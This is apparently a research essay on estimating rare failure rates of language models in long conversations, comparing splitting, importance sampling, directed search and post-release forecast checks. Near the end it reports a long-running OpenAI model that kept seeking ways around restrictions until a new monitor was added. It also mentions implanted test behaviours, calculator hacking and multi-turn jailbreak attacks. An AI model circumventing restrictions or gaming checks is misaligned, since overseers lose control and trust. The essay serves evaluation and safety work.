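Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is a long delusional spiral in which the model has a 50% chance of failing, and everything else follows the table above. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no spirals. If it contains none, the forecast risk for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 conversations would be 1 in 178, when the true risk is 1 in 2. A larger sample of short conversations wouldn't correct this.

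A similar objection appears in the discussion of *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, which blends a model with an unsafe one and extrapolates back to the original. If the unsafe model calls people "numbskull", blending in more of it makes that word more common but not "buffoon". The extrapolation would therefore miss the insults of a model that usually says "buffoon".

The obvious remedy is to fit a separate line for the longest stratum. A tester could take 1,000 prefixes that end after turn 100 and have the new model answer each one 500 times. This requires 500,000 replies but no new user messages. Like any replay, it would miss failures that the new model's own earlier replies cause.

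### Splitting

Many failures in long conversations develop gradually. *Splitting* takes advantage of this by saving conversations that have moved part of the way towards a failure and continuing each of them many times. If every failure passes through points *A* and *B*, its probability is

*P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* after *A*) × *P*(failure after *B*)

Each of these probabilities can be large enough to measure even when their product is tiny. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies the same idea to communication networks whose faults develop over time.

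In the example of the user with the engine that runs without fuel, the model fails if it encourages the user to spend their savings on the engine. Suppose that all conversations about such engines last 200 turns.

| Stage | Conversations run | Turns in each | Reach the end point | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to turn 50: the model agrees that the engine works | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 2% |
| Turns 51 to 100: the model helps to plan a company | 1,000 (50 from each saved conversation) | 50 | 50 | 5% |
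| Turns 101 to 200: the model encourages the user to spend their savings | 1,000 (20 from each saved conversation) | 100 | 20 | 2% |

The estimated failure rate is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 50,000. The test uses 200,000 turns, while ordinary sampling would need 150,000 full conversations, or 30 million turns, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

To branch a conversation properly, the tester has to copy the text, the simulated user's goal and remaining time, and the state of any tools into each branch. The replies must also involve some randomness, or the branches will all be identical.

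The 20 failures at the end provide less information than 20 independent ones because the branches share their early turns. All 20 might descend from two of the original conversations. Even if all the branches were independent, the standard error would be about 34% of the estimate. The tester should trace each failure back to its original conversation and repeat the whole procedure several times to see how much the estimate varies.

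The estimate will also be too low if some failures skip a stage. Suppose that in another 1 in 50,000 conversations, the model never agrees that the engine works but still encourages the user to spend their savings, out of respect for their choices. The tester would discard those conversations at turn 50, and the estimate would be half the true rate.

#### Keeping the unpromising cases

A version called *Weighted Ensemble* avoids this bias by keeping some of the less promising cases. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied it within single replies in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their software generates many replies at once and pauses at set points to sort the unfinished replies into groups. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations, so a rare but promising group gets more than its natural share. The continuations split their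 group's probability, so the estimate is correct on average however the software groups the replies.

Bad groups still make the estimate less precise. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. When the researchers grouped unfinished stories by the model's internal activity early on and by a toxicity score later, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. The toxicity score helped little early on because a story that looks harmless at first can still turn toxic. A grader that scores at turn 20 how close a conversation is to failure could easily have the same problem.

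They also compared it with the method of Angell and colleagues on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,024 replies per run, the average Weighted Ensemble estimate was 14–26% away from the reference rate in three categories, compared with 31–129% for the other method. But each average came from only five runs, and the rates, between 0.25% and 3.8%, were high enough to measure by ordinary sampling.

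#### Splitting applied to prompts and attacks

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied splitting to prompts, using a method called *subset simulation*. It starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the tenth with the most extreme replies, generates similar prompts from those, and repeats. If it takes *m* levels to reach the failure, and a share *s* of the prompts at the last level fail, the estimated probability is

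0.1^(*m* − 1) × *s*

In the frontier-model tests, the failure was an excessively long reply. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, then 20,000. The estimated probability of a reply reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.0335%, based on 3,700 prompts. For GPT-5.4 it was 1.3%, based on 1,900 prompts. On four combinations of open-weight model and failure, the average estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling.

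Eshra and colleagues stress that these rates don't describe real use. The prompts came from random numbers converted into tokens, and using a different small model for the conversion changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

*SCARCE* by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) seems to be the closest anyone has come to splitting conversations. They ran automated 20-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with 2,016 harmful and harmless aims, then used subset simulation on the grader's internal activity to estimate the failure rate at a given turn. The estimates were within 2.6% of the reference rates on average, although the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%.

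That result is less impressive than it sounds, because 5–25% of the attacks succeeded at a given turn. The failures became rare only when the researchers multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as 1 in 1,000. They also had to readjust the method for a different style of attack, because the error was about 42% without the change. They used replies from finished attacks and didn't branch from saved conversations, so splitting whole conversations with a simulated user remains untested, as far as the published studies show.

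### Directed search

A tester who only wants to know whether a failure is possible can search for it directly. In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), the nonprofit Transluce trained language models to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour in open-weight models.

Such training is difficult when the behaviour is very rare, because almost every attempt scores zero and the searching model has little to learn from. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce describes solving this by sampling replies from a separate model and using them to calculate a lower bound on how strongly a prompt brings out the behaviour. The bound rises smoothly as the prompts improve, so the searching model can learn before it has seen many failures.

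Searches of this kind can find many failures. Transluce's *WeirdChat* (2026) catalogues over 1,300 patterns of behaviour in open-weight models, from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. But like other debug testing, a search doesn't show how often users will meet a failure, and a lower bound for one prompt doesn't apply to real use. Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

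A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. According to Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations at once found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. Ten behaviours is a small sample, so the 95% interval for the agent's success rate runs from 35% to 93%. Implanted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

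Wu and Hilton note that any search can become importance sampling if the tester can calculate how much the search changed each input's probability. But nobody knows the probability that real users would write the exact messages in a realistic 100-turn conversation. A tester can instead treat the kind of conversation the search found as a new stratum. Suppose a search finds that the model encourages self-harm after 80 turns of a certain role-play, and usage records show such role-play in 1 in 50,000 conversations. If 30 of 1,000 new test conversations of this kind fail, the stratum adds 3% of 1 in 50,000, or 6 in 10 million, to the estimated overall failure rate.

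Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce also simulated more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations with high-risk users (those experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania). It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. A forecast would still have to weight the failure rates by such users' share of real conversations.

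### Which methods are ready for long conversations

Stratified sampling works for conversations of any length if the tester has a profile and a good simulated user. Directed search has found failures in multi-turn conversations but doesn't estimate how often they occur. The evidence for the other three methods comes almost entirely from single prompts.

| Study | Method | Tested on | Access to the tested model |
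|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Importance sampling | Short random strings, one output token | Internal activity |
| Angell and colleagues | Importance sampling | Single requests | Internal activity |
| Jones and colleagues | Extrapolation | Single requests and multiple-choice questions | Token probabilities, or many replies per request |
| Liu and colleagues | Splitting | Parts of a single reply | Internal activity |
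| Eshra and colleagues | Splitting | Single prompts made from random numbers | Replies only |
| Wang and colleagues | Splitting | Replies from 20-turn attacks | Replies only |

Splitting looks like the best candidate for conversations of hundreds of turns. It needs only the model's replies, and it doesn't multiply a ratio at every turn. A developer could try it first on a failure common enough to measure directly. If a model needlessly refuses something in 1 in 200 long conversations, 10,000 long conversations run without splitting would include about 50 with such a refusal, enough to measure the rate to within about 30%. If splitting gave a very different rate, the developer would know not to trust it for failures too rare to check.

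## Checking the forecast after release

Once people start using the new model, its developer can compare the forecast with what happens. The comparison is convincing only if the developer recorded the forecast and the method of checking it beforehand. Otherwise the developer could easily choose the grader, dates or measure that makes the forecast look good.

### Recording the forecast

Williams and colleagues registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 on an online registry, along with the scoring rule and the statistical tests. They would check the predictions on conversations from days 7 to 21 after release. For a forecast by conversation length, the record should include:

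- the strata, with the predicted share and failure rate of each
- the grader's version and instructions, and the rule for when a conversation ends
- the dates between which conversations must start, and the date when the records close
- the scoring rule and a simple rival forecast, such as the previous model's failure rates
- the result that would make the developer pause or withdraw the model.

The registration should also include the code and the input data. Among the errors Williams and colleagues later corrected, they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, registering it as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made the rival forecast look worse than it was.

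A two-week window suits a forecast for single replies but is too short for many long conversations. Someone who sends five messages a day needs 20 days to reach turn 100. The developer should therefore choose conversations that start within the window, follow them for longer, and treat any still open when follow-up ends as censored. Chats that began with the old model and continued with the new one should form a separate class, because their context contains replies from both models.

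### Scoring each stratum

For their main tests, Williams and colleagues used a score based on how likely the forecast made the actual result. If the forecast failure rate is *p*, and *K* of *N* conversations fail, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]

and lower is better. Suppose a developer forecasts that 2% of conversations of more than 100 turns will fail, compared with 3% for the old model. After release, 24 of 400 fail. The forecast scores 101.5 and the old model's rate scores 95.6, so the developer would have done better to assume no change. The difference of 5.9 means that the result was roughly 350 times as likely under the old rate as under the forecast.

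A forecast of zero would get an infinitely bad score if even one failure occurred. Williams and colleagues avoid this by estimating every rate as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). If a test of 400 long conversations finds no failures, the formula gives a forecast of 0.12%.

Averaging the scores can hide large errors in rare failures. The forecasts for harassment and for disallowed mental health replies were both about 1.7 times too low. But harassment was 12 times as common, so its error added more than ten times as much to the average score. An average across length strata can hide errors in a similar way, so the developer should publish a score for each stratum.

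### Separating errors in the profile from errors in the failure rates

Suppose a model's failure risk in tests is 1 in 10,000 per turn, whatever the length of the conversation. The five-stratum profile then gives a forecast of 50 failures per 100,000 conversations. The table compares this forecast with invented post-release results.

| Length in turns | Forecast share | Actual share | Forecast failures per 100,000 in the stratum | Actual failures per 100,000 in the stratum | Forecast contribution to the total | Actual contribution |
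|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 60% | 58% | 14 | 14 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| 3–10 | 30% | 30% | 50 | 50 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 11–30 | 8% | 9% | 170 | 170 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| 31–100 | 1.8% | 2.6% | 500 | 500 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| More than 100 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2,000 | 6,000 | 4.0 | 24.0 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | | 50.0 | 75.4 |

The longest conversations produce six times as many failures as predicted. The overall failure rate alone would not cause alarm, because it is 1.5 times the forecast, the same as the median error of OpenAI's forecasts.

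If *W* and *p* are the forecast share and failure rate of a stratum, and *W*′ and *p*′ the actual ones, the error in the total is

Σ (*W*′ − *W*)*p* + Σ *W*(*p*′ − *p*) + Σ (*W*′ − *W*)(*p*′ − *p*)

The wrong profile alone adds 9.4 failures per 100,000 conversations (the first sum), and the wrong failure rates alone add 8.0 (the second). The last sum adds another 8.0 because more conversations than expected fell into the stratum that was riskier than expected. The developer needs to correct both the profile and the tests of long conversations.

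A failure rate that looks wrong may still be due to an error in the profile. Suppose half of the long conversations are a new kind of role-play that became popular after release, and 10% of these fail. If the other half still fail 2% of the time, the average is 6%, as in the table. The tests gave the correct failure rate for the conversations they covered, but the profile had no class for the new ones. The developer can check for this by splitting the stratum by subject, persistence and intent. If the gap remains within each group, the next things to check are the simulated users and the test software.

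This comparison needs enough long conversations. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 40 long ones, with 2.4 expected failures instead of the forecast 0.8. Even if the forecast were right, about one such sample in five would contain at least two failures. Grading an extra 1,000 long conversations would be better, because they would contain about 60 failures instead of the forecast 20.

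### Why the profile changes

Williams and colleagues expect use to change with new applications, world events, outside tools and the seasons. Changes to privacy rules can also affect which conversations a developer may sample. They say that their forecasts apply only to the kind of use they sampled, and that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

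People tend to bring larger tasks to a more capable model and stay longer, and the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in duration within a few months. But the number of turns can also fall if the model finishes in one turn what used to take ten. Memory makes length harder to interpret. A user who once kept a single chat open for weeks to preserve its context can now start a new chat every day. Each chat is then recorded as a short conversation, although its first turn may depend on hundreds of earlier turns.

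Safeguards can also shorten conversations. Suppose a monitor ends every chat at turn 50 and the user immediately opens another, so that one 200-turn conversation becomes four of 50 turns. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 at every turn, the chance of at least one failure across the 200 turns stays at 2%. If the risk would have risen tenfold after turn 50, and each new chat resets the risk, the chance falls from 14% to 2%. The failure rate per conversation falls in both cases, but the user's risk falls only in the second, so the records should also show failures per user.

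### When old results can be reweighted

Telephone engineers faced the same problem when customers started using new services. In *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, Wohlin models usage as a set of states and the moves between them, and keeps this structure separate from the probability of each move. If only the probabilities change, engineers can recalculate the reliability without new tests.

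Wohlin warns that the old estimate will probably be too optimistic. Testers concentrate on the parts of a system they expect people to use, so when use changes, people spend more time in parts that were tested less. The recalculation therefore also needs an estimate of how many faults remain in each part.

In Wohlin's invented example, a system has four services and an estimated 15 faults. Testers find and fix seven, and the system meets its target of 50 time units between failures. Wohlin then simulates the expected new use with the eight remaining faults. The first six failures occur at intervals of 1 to 30 time units, so the system would miss its target and needs more testing before its use changes. Wohlin acknowledges that only experience can show whether the method predicts the reliability that users get.

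The upper bound on the failure rate in each stratum can substitute for a count of a language model's remaining faults, which nobody can make. If 400 long conversations produced no failures, the upper bound is 0.75%. When long conversations make up 0.2% of all conversations, they could add at most 1.5 failures per 100,000 conversations to the overall rate. If their share grows to 2%, that maximum rises to 15, and the developer would need 4,000 long conversations without a failure to bring it back to 1.5.

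Reweighting is reasonable if the model and product are unchanged, the old strata still describe how people use them, and the growing strata were well tested. A new feature such as memory requires new tests, because a conversation can now begin in a state that didn't exist before.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its existing tests had not covered the way staff used a new model. The model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had given it to a limited number of staff under monitoring. It took unwanted actions that the pre-deployment evaluations had not revealed. Earlier models had stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to a result that nobody would have approved.

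OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to build new adversarial tests. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the new one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. In replays of a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

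OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should reflect the "distribution and horizon length" of real deployment. The incidents support this, because even with the right mix of tasks, tests would have missed the behavior if they had all ended before the model started looking for a way around a restriction. In one case, the model took an hour to find one. But OpenAI gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how the risk changed with the length of a run or how much the new tests improved OpenAI's forecasts.

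Tests built from incidents are debug tests, so their failure rate doesn't estimate how often users will encounter failures. After training against these tests, the developer also needs new long runs to find out whether the model has improved more generally.

### What outsiders can check

Only the developer can compare a forecast with private conversations, but publishing the comparison also helps outsiders. Sheahan and Carroll tested five OpenAI models on public *WildChat* conversations, and 95% of the estimated failure rates were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in real use.

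An outside researcher can therefore attach a rough margin of error to a similar test. If the public replay finds 20 failures per 100,000 replies, the real rate is probably between about 2 and 220. That range is too wide for a release decision, but it can show that a developer's claim is wrong by a factor of 100. The margin may not apply to other companies' models, because Sheahan and Carroll had private data only from OpenAI.

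Outsiders can also look for differences between models. Within each kind of misbehaviour, the models' order on the public test was moderately similar to their order in real use (an average rank correlation of 0.57). GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the public conversations at about the rate seen in ChatGPT, although the older models that wrote the original replies had not introduced it.

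Outsiders cannot check a forecast for long conversations because the published comparison combines all lengths. Sheahan and Carroll urge AI companies to validate more public datasets against private data, including datasets with long contexts and several sessions. A company could also publish the forecast error for each range of conversation lengths without releasing any private text.

### Limited release

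A developer can also release the model to a small group first and use their conversations to correct the forecast. Real users choose when to leave, whether to argue and what to ask next, so their conversations avoid the weaknesses of replays and simulated users. If the developer randomly assigns people to the old or new model over the same weeks, any difference in conversation length is unlikely to come from the season or the news.

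Checking the forecast after release exposes users to the model's failures. If the invented service gave the model in the table to 1% of its users for a month, about 240 of their 4,000 long conversations would contain a failure. A full release would produce 24,000 such conversations.

The developer can reduce the harm with a stopping rule. If the forecast is that the model will fail in 2% of long conversations, the developer might pause the release as soon as it has failed in nine of the first 200. A model that really fails in 6% of long conversations would have about an 85% chance of triggering the pause, while a model that matches the forecast would have about a 2% chance. For severe harms, such as encouraging self-harm, nine failures are too many, and the developer should pause and investigate after one.

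A short trial can also miss the conversations it is meant to study. After two weeks, only people who talk a lot every day will have passed turn 100. The choice of users matters as much as the length of the trial. Employees and vetted customers may accept the risk more knowingly than the public, but evaluators can learn little from their conversations about someone who talks to a chatbot every night because they are lonely.

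### What official guidance requires

The main official text is the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

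The code comes close to requiring tests that match real use. Signatories must "match the expected use context" when eliciting a model's abilities and tendencies, and their evaluations must have *external validity*, meaning that the results can stand in for behaviour outside the test. One way to show this is to document how the test differs from real conditions. A developer that tests a chatbot for ten turns when some people use it for hundreds would have good reason to document that difference.

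But the code never mentions the distribution of conversation lengths or sets a minimum number of turns. Its examples of matching the use context include equivalent tools and supporting software, but not equivalent users. It names "multi-turn interactions" as a particular concern for harmful manipulation and requires enough computing power for "sufficiently long" evaluation runs, but it doesn't define how long that is. A company could plausibly comply without measuring the length of its users' conversations.

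The provisions for after release are more specific. Signatories must monitor their models and update their safety report if a material change in use undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. For their most capable models, they must generally update the report at least every six months. They must also report a model's involvement in a death within 10 days of learning of it, and its involvement in serious harm to mental or physical health within 15 days. These incident reports must include the chain of events, so they could show how long a harmful conversation lasted, but not how many equally long conversations did no harm.

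European Commission guidance allows for formal updates to the code as technology and experience change. A requirement to publish conversation lengths from tests alongside those from real use would fit easily into the existing safety reports. In the United States, the federal standards agency NIST (2026) used three workshops and a literature review to study the monitoring of released AI systems, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.
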